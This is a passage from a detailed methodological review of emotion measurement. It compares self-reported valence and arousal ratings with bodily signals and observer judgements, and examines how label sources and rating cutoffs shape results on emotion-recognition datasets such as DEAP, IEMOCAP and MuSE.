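Cuve and colleagues next looked for dimensions that ratings and signals might share, using a method similar to factor analysis. They found two, which together accounted for just over half the variation. Ratings contributed 57% to the first and bodily signals 43%, which indicates some coherence between them. Bodily signals contributed more than 99% to the second. Heart rate and skin conductance varied together along it, but reported valence and arousal did not.

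The team thinks this second pattern resembles the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or significant. Someone who sees a picture of a mug after many landscapes might react this way and still truthfully report feeling nothing. If the pattern does reflect this response, much of what the sensors pick up during picture viewing is interest or surprise, which SAM has no scale for.

When the team averaged the data over participants for each picture, ratings and signals agreed better, as the formula for averages predicts. They also trained a classifier to label each trial's picture as negative, neutral or positive, and it was right 50% of the time on test data, compared with 33% for guessing. The classifier used the two shared dimensions, and participants' own ratings had helped to form the first of these, so the 50% is not the accuracy of bodily signals alone.

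*Action-value processing underlies the role of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, a study of how people regulate their feelings, found a far weaker relationship. To check its pictures, the study used facial and skin signals to predict their normative ratings. Frown activity explained 0.07% of the variation in valence norms (a correlation of about 0.03), even after the study excluded roughly the middle third of the pictures. Skin conductance explained 0.2% of the variation in arousal norms (a correlation of about 0.04). Both results were statistically significant, which takes several thousand trials for effects this small. Smile muscle activity was not a significant predictor.

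Part of the weakness comes from using norms, which are other people's average ratings, as the target. If a participant loves snakes, their response will count as an error even if the electrodes record their pleasure perfectly. But norms usually predict a person's own ratings of such varied pictures fairly well, so using them as the target can't explain why the figures are so close to zero.

Single pictures may also be too brief or too mild to set off a coordinated reaction. *The Tie That Binds?* (Mauss, Levenson and colleagues, 2005) instead used a film with amusing and sad parts, and tracked people's experience, facial behaviour and physiology second by second. Within individuals, reported feelings and facial behaviour were closely related, but physiology, including heartbeat and sweating, was only modestly related to either. More intense amusement was associated with a closer link between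 facial behaviour and physiology, but more intense sadness was not. A stronger stimulus may therefore make these responses more closely related for some feelings.

### Ageing, thin air and daily life

Coherence may also depend on participants' age and how they handle their emotions. According to the introduction of *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*, people who suppress their emotions show a weaker link between feelings and bodily responses, while accepting an emotion preserves that link. Some film studies find that older adults report at least as much arousal as younger ones but have smaller bodily responses. For sadness, however, one study found greater coherence in older adults.

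The registered report will test this with 120 people in three groups of 40. A group of adults aged 60 to 80 and a group of younger adults will breathe normal air. A second younger group will breathe air with about 12% oxygen, equivalent to an altitude of around 4,000 metres. Everyone will rate emotional pictures while sensors record their heart rate and skin conductance. The main measure will be the correlation between each person's arousal ratings and their own signals. The team expects this correlation to be weaker in the older adults and in the younger adults breathing low-oxygen air.

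The study has no results yet. If coherence between the ratings and the physiological signals falls, it will be hard to tell which of the two is responsible, because lack of oxygen can make people tired and inattentive as well as change their heartbeat. So the team plans to measure tiredness and the quality of people's answers. With 40 people per group, the study will reliably detect only medium-to-large differences.

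Heart rate changes when people climb stairs, drink coffee or argue. To filter out changes caused by movement, *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* used wearable sensors to prompt people to report their feelings when their heart activity changed a lot without movement. Each person had several recurring bodily patterns, but the number and nature of these patterns differed between people, as did the ratings and emotion words that went with them. A rule such as "this pattern means tense" might therefore work for one person but not another.

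Results for stress are similar. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* cites an earlier review of a standard laboratory stress task, in which only 25% of studies found an association between reported stress and cardiovascular measures. This low percentage is compatible with a weak but real link. If the true correlation were 0.24 and every study had 40 participants, only about a third of the studies would find a significant result.

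### No fingerprint for fear

Many developers claim that their systems can detect fear, anger or sadness from the body, rather than only a position on the valence-arousal plane. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies of adults without clinical conditions. It tested whether each of these emotions has its own pattern in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and similar functions.

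"Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?" compares two hypotheses. Under the fingerprint hypothesis, instances of anger vary somewhat but share a bodily pattern that distinguishes them from fear. Under the population hypothesis, the body prepares for whatever the situation requires. A man who shouts at another driver and a man who silently fumes in a meeting are both angry, but their heart rates should differ because the first is working his muscles and lungs harder.

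Emotions affected the body, with about 59% of the autonomic measures rising on average across emotions, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied considerably between studies, and the method of provoking it, such as films or imagery, explained little of that variation. Correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results) made the average effects even smaller.

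Siegel and colleagues discuss a version of the fingerprint hypothesis in which a clear physiological pattern emerges only with strong emotions. Supporters can therefore reply that laboratory emotions are too weak to show it. Laboratory studies can hardly rule this out, but a pattern that appears only in extreme situations would not help a system meant to work in classrooms or cars.

The meta-analysis tested named emotions rather than valence and arousal, and it left out facial muscle activity, so bodily signals may still carry information about SAM ratings. It also provides little evidence about individual patterns. If Anna's heart always speeds up when she is afraid and Ben's always slows down, the average shows no change, but a model could still learn Anna's pattern from her own recordings. The finding is mainly evidence against a universal rule for inferring a stranger's emotion from their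 heartbeat and sweat.

### How repeatable the signals are

A weak correlation between ratings and signals may also come from error in the signals. Larson and colleagues measured students' startle blinks twice, four weeks apart. Blink strength was very stable, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90 between sessions. But the difference in blink strength between emotional and neutral pictures was only moderately stable when students saw new pictures the second time, and poorly stable when they saw the same ones again.

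This is a common problem with differences. Someone with a strong blink will blink strongly at everything, and that part cancels when the researcher subtracts one condition from the other, while the errors of both conditions remain. If two scores each have reliability $R$, equal variances and a correlation of $c$ with each other, the reliability of their difference is

$$R_D = \frac{R-c}{1-c}$$

With $R=0.85$ and an invented but plausible $c=0.75$, the reliability of the difference is only 0.40. Larson and colleagues standardised each student's blinks before subtracting, so the formula doesn't apply exactly to their data. But it shows how a stable reflex can give an unstable measure of emotion.

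The poor result for repeated pictures may have a different cause. Itkes and colleagues found that reactions fade with repetition, and students who remember a picture may also control their reaction better. In Larson's study, the gain from new pictures came from the contrast between arousing and calm pictures, not from the contrast between unpleasant and pleasant ones, which the startle blink is supposed to capture. The samples were also small, at 26 and 23 students, after the team excluded 22 others for lack of usable blinks. With 26 people, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily appear as anything from 0.1 to 0.75.

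*Looking at pictures* provides some evidence that facial muscle responses are reliable. Eleven of its pictures had also appeared in the team's earlier study, and both the ratings and the facial responses to them were consistent across the two samples. Heart rate and especially skin conductance were somewhat less consistent. These comparisons are again of group responses to pictures, so one person's frown at one picture is likely to be much less reliable.

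### Correcting for error on both sides

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Suppose an observed rating $X$ and an observed signal $Y$ each consist of a true value plus random error, and that the two errors are unrelated. The errors add to the variances of $X$ and $Y$ but not to their covariance, so

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_X R_Y}}$$

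where $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation.

The estimated correlation between a typical person's arousal ratings and their skin conductance is 0.24. A reasonable value for the reliability of the ratings is 0.79, the level of agreement between one person's two sets of arousal ratings in Seow and Hauser's study of sounds. The reliability of a single skin response is much less certain, so the table gives the corrected correlation for several possible values of it.

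| Reliability of a single skin response | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 |

In the first row, where all the error is in the ratings, the correction raises the correlation only from 0.24 to 0.27. Careless or wavering ratings therefore explain very little of the mismatch. For the true correlation to reach 1, the reliability of a skin response would have to be

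$$R_Y = \frac{0.24^2}{0.79} \approx 0.07$$

so 93% of the variation in a person's skin responses would have to be random error. That seems too much, even for a signal that jumps with every deep breath. A value somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 is easier to believe, and it leaves a true correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

The correction accounts only for random error. If a participant always takes arousal to mean wakefulness, her ratings are reliable, and the formula does not correct the misunderstanding. Nor does it correct for an orienting response that occurs whenever a new kind of picture appears. The corrected figure also describes measures free of random error, which nobody has. It is useful for deciding whether feelings and sweat are related, but a model has to learn from the uncorrected data, where the correlation is 0.24.

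### When the rating and the signal disagree

A man might rate his arousal at 2 after a clip during which his skin conductance rose sharply. Apart from random error, the mismatch has three explanations, each of which fits a different view of emotion.

| Explanation | Who would favour it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| His rating is wrong | Theorists who think one central mechanism drives feeling, face and body together | Signals predict behaviour such as avoidance better than ratings do, and better instructions bring ratings closer to signals |
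| His skin conductance is a poor marker of the feeling | Those who, like LeDoux, treat reports of conscious feeling as the gold standard | Agreement improves when researchers combine signals or control for light, breathing and movement |
| The two measure different things | Theorists who think that feelings and bodily responses need not occur together, such as Russell | A gap remains between reliable measures, and each predicts something that the other does not |

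*Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) calls the idea of a central mechanism the latent view and associates it with Ekman and the psychologist Robert Levenson, among others. On this view, a charging bear activates fear, and fear then produces the feeling, the expression and the racing heart. If a person's face and body both contradict their report, the view gives an observer some reason to suspect the report. It does not strictly imply that the report is false, since the person could also be hiding or controlling their reaction.

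The opposite position, which Mauss and colleagues call the emergent view, holds that there is no central mechanism. Feelings, expressions and bodily changes each have their own causes, and people call the combination fear when enough of them happen to occur together. Lang was somewhere in between. He wrote in 1988 that reports, behaviour and bodily activation are "only loosely coupled", so he would hardly have expected skin conductance to confirm every rating on his scale.

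Hamzani and colleagues' comparison of instructions suggests that part of the usual mismatch comes from reporting errors, because some people rate the picture instead of their own feelings. But a simple version of the latent view also predicts that all pairs of responses cohere about equally, whereas in the 2005 film study, reported feelings matched facial expressions much better than they matched physiological responses.

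Drug experiments count against treating bodily signals as the more accurate measure. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* cites research in which suppressing the autonomic nervous system did not change how much stress people reported during a stressful task. If the reports had depended on a racing heart, they should have dropped. The experiments show that reported stress can stay the same while the bodily response changes. This evidence against bodily signals is not conclusive, because the participants knew that the task was stressful and could have based their answers on that.

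The best evidence that ratings and signals measure partly different things is the second dimension that Cuve and colleagues found. In it, heart rate and skin conductance varied together, in a pattern unrelated to what people said they felt. Random electrode noise would not produce this pattern, so it must have come from the body, possibly from breathing. A deep breath affects both signals, and the study did not record breathing. If the pattern disappeared after a correction for breathing, the signals would look like poor markers that better processing could improve. If it remained and predicted, say, which pictures people later remembered, there would be good reason to regard it as a separate reaction.

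It seems most likely that ratings and autonomic signals overlap only in part, and that poor instructions and noisy sensors make the overlap look smaller than it is. Agreement between the two therefore supports a rating more strongly than disagreement counts against it. Someone who marks 8 for arousal and sweats was probably aroused, but sweating doesn't prove a rating of 2 wrong, because the person may be calm and curious, or too warm.

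Deleting the trials on which rating and signal disagree would be a mistake. The remaining trials would be the easiest to predict from the signal, so a model would score better on them than on a new person whose ratings and signals do not always match. It is safer to keep every trial and report the correlation between ratings and signals within each person, including how many people show no correlation.

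## Checking ratings against expressions and onlookers' judgements

Onlookers can also provide an outside check on a SAM rating. If a woman marks 2 for valence after a conversation, someone who watched her may have noticed that she looked unhappy. In the film study by Mauss and colleagues, reported feelings correlated more closely with facial behaviour than with heartbeat or sweating, so expressions are a promising check. Many researchers, however, replace the person's own rating with onlookers' judgements instead of comparing the two.

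### One scale, two questions

SAM was designed for people to rate their own feelings, but makers of speech datasets often have observers use it to rate how a speaker seems to feel. For *IEMOCAP*, Busso and colleagues (2008) filmed ten actors talking in pairs. Two evaluators then watched the videos and rated each turn of the dialogue by choosing one of five SAM figures per dimension, so the ratings are observer labels. The two evaluators' combined ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 for valence and 0.61 for arousal, which speech researchers often call activation. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of one evaluator's ratings would be about 0.68 for valence and 0.44 for arousal.

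The EMOVOME dataset consists of 999 WhatsApp voice messages that 100 Spanish speakers had sent to their contacts before joining the study. In *Emotional Voice Messages (EMOVOME) database*, Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues (2024) had three lay raters and a psychologist judge each message on a five-point SAM, then grouped the scores into three classes. Agreement between pairs of raters (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.61 to 0.75 for valence but only 0.08 to 0.41 for arousal. The choice of messages probably widened this gap, because the team guaranteed a spread in valence by asking each speaker for equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative messages but set no quota for arousal.

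One reason to use onlookers is that continuous self-reports are intrusive and expensive to collect, as Rietveld (2020) notes in *The Effect of Temporal Supervision on the Prediction of Self-reported Emotion*. Another is that researchers can't ask the speakers in an old podcast how they felt. The table is based mainly on a comparison of datasets in *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2020). Not all of these datasets use SAM.

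| Whose judgement the labels record | Datasets |
|---|---|
| The person's own | DEAP, MAHNOB-HCI, DECAF, ASCERTAIN, DREAMER, CASE |
| Outside observers' | SEMAINE, MSP-IMPROV, MELD, EMOVOME |
| The person's own and outside observers' | IEMOCAP, AMIGOS |
| The person's own, their conversation partner's and outside observers' | K-EmoCon |

A model trained on DEAP's ratings learns to predict what people say they feel, while one trained on EMOVOME learns to predict how a few listeners would judge a message. It would be wrong to advertise the second model as detecting the sender's feelings. How wrong depends on how well self-reports and listeners' judgements agree, which researchers can test only on episodes that have both.

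### A debate rated from three sides

Park and colleagues recruited 32 students in South Korea for 16 debates, each about ten minutes long, on whether to accept Yemeni refugees on the island of Jeju. Afterwards, the debaters watched the footage and rated their own and their opponent's arousal and valence from 1 to 5 for every five seconds. Five outside raters did the same for all the debaters. All the raters used numbered scales with verbal labels rather than SAM.

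The debaters rated themselves while watching video of their own faces. Park and colleagues told them to report what they had felt, not what their faces showed, but acknowledge that the footage may have pushed them towards an observer's view. Any such shift should have raised their agreement with the outside raters, but agreement was generally low on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

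Agreement could be low here even if people did not misread each other badly. Most ratings were neutral, and when ratings hardly vary, a few mismatches are enough to lower alpha. Park and colleagues also point out that people in a formal debate tend to hide their irritation, so there may have been little to see.

For 20 of the 32 debaters, self-ratings of arousal agreed better with the outside raters than with the opponent, even though the opponent took part in the conversation. The average advantage was 0.14. The comparison favours the outside raters, because Park and colleagues combined five outside ratings by majority vote, while each debater had only one opponent. A fair coin tossed 32 times gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about one time in five, although the average gap is harder to attribute to chance.

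### Actors who rated themselves

Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *The expression and perception of emotions*, asked six of the IEMOCAP actors to rate their own improvised scenes with the same tools as the outside evaluators. The actors' choice of emotion name matched the evaluators' majority 60% of the time, while individual evaluators matched it 79% of the time. The evaluators had an advantage because their own votes helped form the majority. In a fairer analysis that left out one rater at a time, adding any of the six actors still lowered the overall agreement on emotion names.

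The valence and arousal ratings showed no such mismatch. Two evaluators and the actor rated each turn, and Busso and Narayanan correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other two.

| Rater left out | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| The actor | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The actors' ratings seem to agree with the other raters' as well as anyone else's do. However, the test was not very sensitive, because when an evaluator was left out, the actor supplied half of the average. An actor with an unusual view would therefore have lowered the evaluators' agreement figures as well. The actors used the ends of the scale more often, giving 20% of turns the highest or lowest valence score, compared with 13% for the evaluators.

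It is also unclear whether improvising actors report what they felt or what they tried to show. Someone who plays a man losing his job may feel a little of his despair, or may only remember trying to show it. Busso and Narayanan treat the self-ratings as a guide to the emotion the actor intended, which is a more modest claim than saying they record what the actor felt.

### Gamers who forgot the camera, more or less

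Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2009), in *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech*, used recordings of 28 people playing the shooting game Unreal Tournament in teams of two. To provoke emotion, the experimenters had each player bring a friend, offered bonuses, and inserted sudden deaths, monsters and faulty controls into the game. After each session, the players watched video of their own faces alongside the game and rated their felt arousal and valence every ten seconds on continuous scales.

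Six observers later rated 2,400 snippets of the players' speech, with three observers per snippet. They saw and heard the players but not the game. The observers' average correlated with the players' own ratings at 0.33 for arousal and 0.41 for valence. Most of the observers' average ratings were near neutral, partly because averaging pulls ratings towards the middle.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the players used the scale. *How Does Real Affect Affect Affect Recognition In Speech?* (Truong, 2009) reports that players sometimes had trouble telling "passive" from "neutral" on the arousal scale. They also could not pause the video, while the observers could replay each snippet. But the observers had trouble with arousal too. When they unknowingly rated the same snippet twice, the agreement between their two ratings (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.80 for valence and only 0.48 for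 arousal.

The observers did not agree especially well with each other. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of recordings, reported in *Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data* (2008), agreement between observers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, and agreement between players and observers was only somewhat lower. So part of the apparent gap between felt and perceived emotion is ordinary disagreement between people rating the same clip.

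Truong and colleagues then trained one set of voice models on the players' ratings and another on the average of the observers' ratings. They tested each model on players whose speech was not in its training data.

| Label the model had to predict | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Players' own ratings | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Observers' average | 0.55 | 0.41 |

These are correlations between predictions and labels. For the players' own valence ratings, the model's average error was no smaller than it would have been from always answering "neutral". A later analysis, *Speech-based recognition of self-reported and observed emotion in a dimensional space*, used the players' words as well as the sound of their voices, and again found self-reported emotion much harder to recognise than observed emotion.

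It would be interesting if the voice carried traces of feeling that observers miss. A rough calculation suggests that these models did not find any. If a voice reveals feeling only through what observers can also perceive, the expected correlation between a model's output and the felt rating is the product of two others, model with observers and observers with players:

$$0.55 \times 0.33 \approx 0.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.41 \times 0.41 \approx 0.17$$

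for arousal and valence. The models trained on the players' own ratings reached 0.25 and 0.18. The small surplus for arousal could easily come from error in the observers' ratings, which makes the product too low. Newer models might do better, of course.

### Newer models, same gap

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested much stronger speech and language models. They trained the models on observer labels from thousands of podcast snippets, then scored them against both observer labels and self-reports on two other datasets, IEMOCAP and MuSE. MuSE contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each, which speakers rated for arousal and valence straight after speaking.

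Compared directly, without a model, the two kinds of label agreed far better in one dataset than in the other. The figures are concordance correlations, which are like ordinary correlations but also drop when one set of ratings is higher or more spread out than the other.

| Dataset | Arousal: self with observers | Valence: self with observers |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| MuSE | −0.04 | 0.30 |

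El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the self-reports explains the difference, because the IEMOCAP actors rated themselves after watching their recordings. Acting seems a more likely explanation, since the debaters and gamers also watched their recordings and their ratings still agreed poorly with those of observers.

Actors try to make an emotion visible, so their self-ratings should match observers' ratings more closely than ordinary speakers' do. Agreement is also harder to reach in MuSE because each self-rating covers two minutes, while observers judged segments of about 12 seconds. But averaging the observers' ratings over each monologue raised agreement on valence only to 0.35 and left agreement on arousal at −0.18.

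The models' scores followed the same pattern.

| Test | Against observer labels | Against self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, arousal from the voice | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence from the voice | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MuSE, arousal from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence from the words | 0.62 | 0.32 |

On MuSE, a voice model predicted perceived arousal reasonably well but was useless for predicting the arousal that speakers reported. A developer who had tested it only against observer labels would not have discovered this.

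El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how personally significant each passage in MuSE was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. The same model's valence predictions reached 0.8 against self-reports for the most significant passages, but were near zero for the least significant. People may well show more of what they feel when the subject matters to them. However, significant passages may also be more strongly positive or negative, and a wider range of valence raises the score by itself. The study found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but this does not rule out that explanation, because very good and very bad events cancel out in a linear correlation.

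### What an actor was told to express

Acted speech often comes with a third kind of label, the emotion the speaker was told to perform. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the instructed emotion with listeners' judgements in Emozionalmente, a collection of 6,902 clips acted by 431 Italian speakers. Five listeners judged each clip, choosing among six emotions and neutrality.

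The instruction given to a speaker is not a SAM rating, and it may not match what the speaker felt. A speaker told to sound frightened may be enjoying himself, and nobody asked the speakers how they felt. The study is still useful here because it shows how much the results depend on whose answer is treated as correct.

Individual listeners named the intended emotion 66% of the time. Each clip had five listeners, and their most common answer matched the intended emotion for 79% of clips, ranging from 67% for fear to 92% for neutrality. It always matched when all five agreed, but matched only 48% of the time when it had two votes and no other answer tied with it.

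Observer labels are not always easier for a model to predict than labels from the speaker's side. Here, the best model recovered the instruction with an average hit rate of 0.83 across the seven categories, compared with 0.75 for the best model trained and tested on the listeners' plurality label. An instruction contains no rating error, and these speakers were trying to convey it, whereas a plurality of five listeners can change with one vote.

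The choice of training label mattered much less than the choice of test label. Models trained on the instructions reached 0.74 when scored against the plurality, and models trained on the plurality reached 0.73. Training on all five votes also gave 0.74, but the predicted probabilities were much closer to the actual split of votes. If two listeners hear joy, two hear surprise and one hears fear, such a model can give joy and surprise equal probability.

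Giordano and colleagues use the term "label authority" for the choice of which observation defines success, and treat it as separate from reliability.

### Why onlookers' labels look better

Researchers usually average several observers, which makes the labels more reliable but cannot remove a mistake that all the observers make. Suppose that a man with a naturally flat voice sounds sad to everyone. Write observer $i$'s rating as

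$$o_i = f + b + e_i$$

where $f$ is the speaker's feeling, $b$ the misreading that all observers share, and $e_i$ the observer's own error. If these are independent, with invented variances of 1, 1 and 2, the average of $n$ observers has a reliability of $2/(2+2/n)$ and a correlation with the feeling of $1/\sqrt{2+2/n}$.

| Observers | Reliability | Correlation with the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
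| 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With enough onlookers, the labels become perfectly reliable but still miss half of the variation in what the speaker felt.

Observers also judge the same cues that the model receives. If a flat voice leads listeners to answer "sad", a model can learn the same rule from the recording and score well, whatever the speaker feels. This fits the errors in Emozionalmente, where models most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness, as the listeners did. A speaker's self-report can reflect things that cannot be heard in the voice, such as a worry she has decided not to mention.

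Truong and colleagues point out that the same few observers rated both the training and the test snippets, so a model could learn how they used the scale. Each player, however, was a new rater whose habits the model had not been trained on. Some of the poor performance on self-reports therefore reflects error and scale use, and the results do not justify concluding that voices reveal almost nothing about feelings.

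### Choosing the label by the claim

A simple rule is to write down what the system is supposed to report to its users, then take the test labels from the people who could judge whether those reports are true.

Suppose a clinic wants an app that follows patients' moods between appointments from short voice notes. The app has to detect whether a patient feels worse than last week, so the patient should give the rating, preferably straight after each recording and before hearing it played back. Observer labels may still help with training, since they are cheaper and more plentiful. But the clinic should judge the app against patients' own ratings, because observers may overlook patients who have learned to sound cheerful, and those are the patients it most needs to notice.

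A program for practising job interviews instead tells users how they come across, for example "you come across as tense". Truong describes a similar idea by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard, an "affective mirror" that helps people see how they appear to others. The labels for such a program should come from several onlookers per recording, ideally people who conduct interviews. If a candidate felt calm but sounded tense to all of them, the program should tell her she sounded tense, so her own SAM rating of 2 for arousal would be the wrong label to train on.

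## Turning ratings into training labels

Most researchers who use participants' own ratings as training labels first convert each nine-point rating into "high" or "low". This conversion determines which recordings get the same label and how well a model can score by always giving the same answer.

### The design of DEAP

Many researchers train models on DEAP, a public dataset of people watching music videos. Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues (2012) began with 120 videos. They found half through emotional tags that listeners had given songs on Last.fm and picked the other half by hand. For nearly every video, they used software to extract the minute it scored as most emotional. Between 14 and 16 online volunteers then rated each excerpt on a nine-point SAM, and the team kept 40 excerpts with strong and consistent ratings, ten from each quarter of the valence-arousal plane.

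In the laboratory, 32 people aged 19 to 37 watched all 40 excerpts while sensors recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) and other signals such as skin conductance, breathing and pulse. After each excerpt, the SAM figures appeared on screen with the numbers 1 to 9 underneath. Participants could click anywhere below or between the numbers, so a rating of 6.4 was possible. The public files contain these ratings as decimals, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Dataset Summary*. Participants also rated how much they liked each video, which is a separate question because people can enjoy a song that makes them sad.

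| Excerpts chosen to be | Average valence | Average arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant and calm | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Unpleasant and exciting | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Pleasant and calm | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Pleasant and exciting | 6.6 | 5.9 |

These averages are less extreme than one might expect after such careful selection. For arousal, all four lie within one point of the scale's midpoint. Individual ratings varied widely within each group, and Koelstra and colleagues suggest that differences in musical taste, mood and use of the scale may have contributed.

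The team labeled ratings above the midpoint of the scale "high" and the rest "low". For each participant, they trained a simple classifier on 39 videos and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each video had been tested. They reported accuracy and the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of a class that the classifier identifies) and precision (the share of its predictions for that class that are correct). They averaged F1 over the two classes, so a classifier that always predicts the same class scores poorly.

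| Basis of the prediction | Arousal: accuracy | Arousal: F1 | Valence: accuracy | Valence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | 62.0% | 0.58 | 57.6% | 0.56 |
| Other bodily signals | 57.0% | 0.53 | 62.7% | 0.61 |
| Sound and images of the video | 65.1% | 0.62 | 61.8% | 0.61 |
| Always the participant's more common class | 64.4% | 0.39 | 58.6% | 0.37 |

Predictions from brain activity were slightly less accurate than always giving the participant's more common answer. Their F1 scores were above the 0.50 expected from guessing each class in proportion to its frequency, so the signals carried some information about the ratings. But the best arousal predictions came from the video itself, which contains nothing about how the participant reacted. This is possible because a classifier trained on one person's ratings can learn that person's taste from the videos alone.

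### Where other datasets get their labels

*Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues, 2025) reviews 216 papers and describes the six datasets that researchers in this field use most.

| Dataset | Participants and clips | Who supplies the usual labels | Form of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP | 32 people, 40 music videos | Participants | Ratings from 1 to 9 |
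| MAHNOB-HCI | 27 people, 20 clips | Participants | Ratings from 1 to 9, and an emotion name |
| DREAMER | 23 people, 18 film clips | Participants | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
| AMIGOS | 40 people, 16 short clips | Participants, with separate ratings by three observers | Ratings from 1 to 9, and an emotion name |
| SEED | 15 people, 15 film clips | Researchers | Positive, neutral or negative |
| SEED-IV | 15 people, 72 film clips | Researchers | Happy, sad, fearful or neutral |

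*AMIGOS* (Miranda-Correa, Abadi and colleagues, 2017) also used four long videos, which some participants watched alone and others in groups. Watching in a group can change both what people feel and what they show, so it seems wise to keep those recordings separate from the ones made with short clips.

In *DREAMER*, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2017) followed good practice by telling participants to rate what they actually felt, not what the clip was meant to make them feel. However, the clips lasted up to six and a half minutes and the analysis used only the signals from the last 60 seconds, so the ratings and signals may cover different periods. This does little harm if ratings depend heavily on the ending, as the peak-end rule predicts, but if the most intense moment came earlier, the label describes something missing from the model's input.

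After each clip in SEED, participants reported what they had felt, but the researchers used their own classification of the clips as the labels. Stimulus labels like these are unsuitable for testing whether a model can detect differences between people who watch the same film.

Kukhilava and colleagues trained four neural networks on these datasets and tested them on people left out of the training data. On DEAP, no network was more accurate than always guessing the more common class. On SEED, the best network was right 55% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common class. Clip labels may explain part of the difference, because a network can succeed by recognising the clip. But SEED also has longer clips, more electrodes and three clearly different moods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

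DEAP allows a more direct comparison, because its files also contain the quadrant of the valence-arousal plane for which the experimenters chose each video. In *DEAP DIVE*, Hoffsommer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that participants' own ratings placed 671 of the 1,280 recordings (52%) in a different quadrant. They used the experimenters' label for most of their tests because participants' ratings are less consistent. That is a poor reason if the aim is to detect how a particular participant felt, since the experimenters' label is consistent only because it is the same for every participant.

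Hoffsommer and colleagues trained a model on horizontal eye movements alone. It identified the quarter that the experimenters had assigned to each video about 70% of the time, even for people it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell to about 44% when the participants' own ratings supplied the labels. The researchers suggest that the eyes may have followed the action on the screen, which would let the model identify the video instead of the feeling.

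### What a cut at 5 costs

The usual way to make two classes from a nine-point scale is to call ratings up to 5 "low" and the rest "high". Ratings of 5.1 and 8.9 then receive the same label, while 4.9 and 5.1 receive opposite ones. If ratings follow a bell curve and the cut falls at their average, the correlation between the two-class label and any signal that varies linearly with the rating is

$$r_{\text{cut}} = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,r$$

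The estimated correlation of 0.24 between one person's arousal ratings and skin conductance would drop to 0.19. A researcher would need roughly 57% more recordings to estimate the relationship as precisely as with the original ratings, which is a large loss for datasets with a few dozen participants.

Researchers disagree on the cutoff for a high rating. Kukhilava and colleagues counted seven rules for the DEAP dataset alone, and the choice of rule changes how many recordings count as high.

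| Ratings called "low" | High valence | High arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or below | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| 4 or below | 72.2% | 71.3% |

Moving the cutoff alone would raise the valence accuracy of a model that always outputs "high" from 56.5% to 72.2%. Kukhilava and colleagues propose a common cutoff of 4.5 for the nine-point datasets. Any common cutoff would make results easier to compare, but 4.5 is an odd choice because 5 is the neutral point, so a slightly unpleasant 4.7 would be labelled "high valence". For DREAMER, they propose treating 3 or below as low, which puts the neutral figure in the same class as the most unpleasant one.

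Unequal classes also make accuracy hard to interpret. In DREAMER, 61% of valence labels are low. Katsigiannis and Ramzan report an accuracy of 62.5% from EEG and compare it with 54.4% for guessing in proportion to the classes. Always answering "low" would have scored about 61%, so the EEG added very little. In *Emotion Recognition Using Wearables* (2019), Saganowski, Dutkowiak and colleagues found that only two of their 27 selected studies mentioned unequal classes. In the newer review by Kukhilava and colleagues, nearly 99% of experiments reported accuracy but only 22% reported an F1 score.

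Training can compensate for unequal classes, but it can also make a larger share of detections wrong. *Electroencephalogram Emotion Recognition via AUC Maximization* (Xiao, 2024) uses DEAP's liking ratings, which split about two to one around 5. It replaces the usual training with a method that rewards a classifier for ranking members of one class above members of the other. The share of the smaller class that the classifier found rose from 41.6% to 79.7%, and the F1 score rose from 0.506 to 0.632. These figures imply that the share of its detections of that class that were correct fell from about 65% to 52%.

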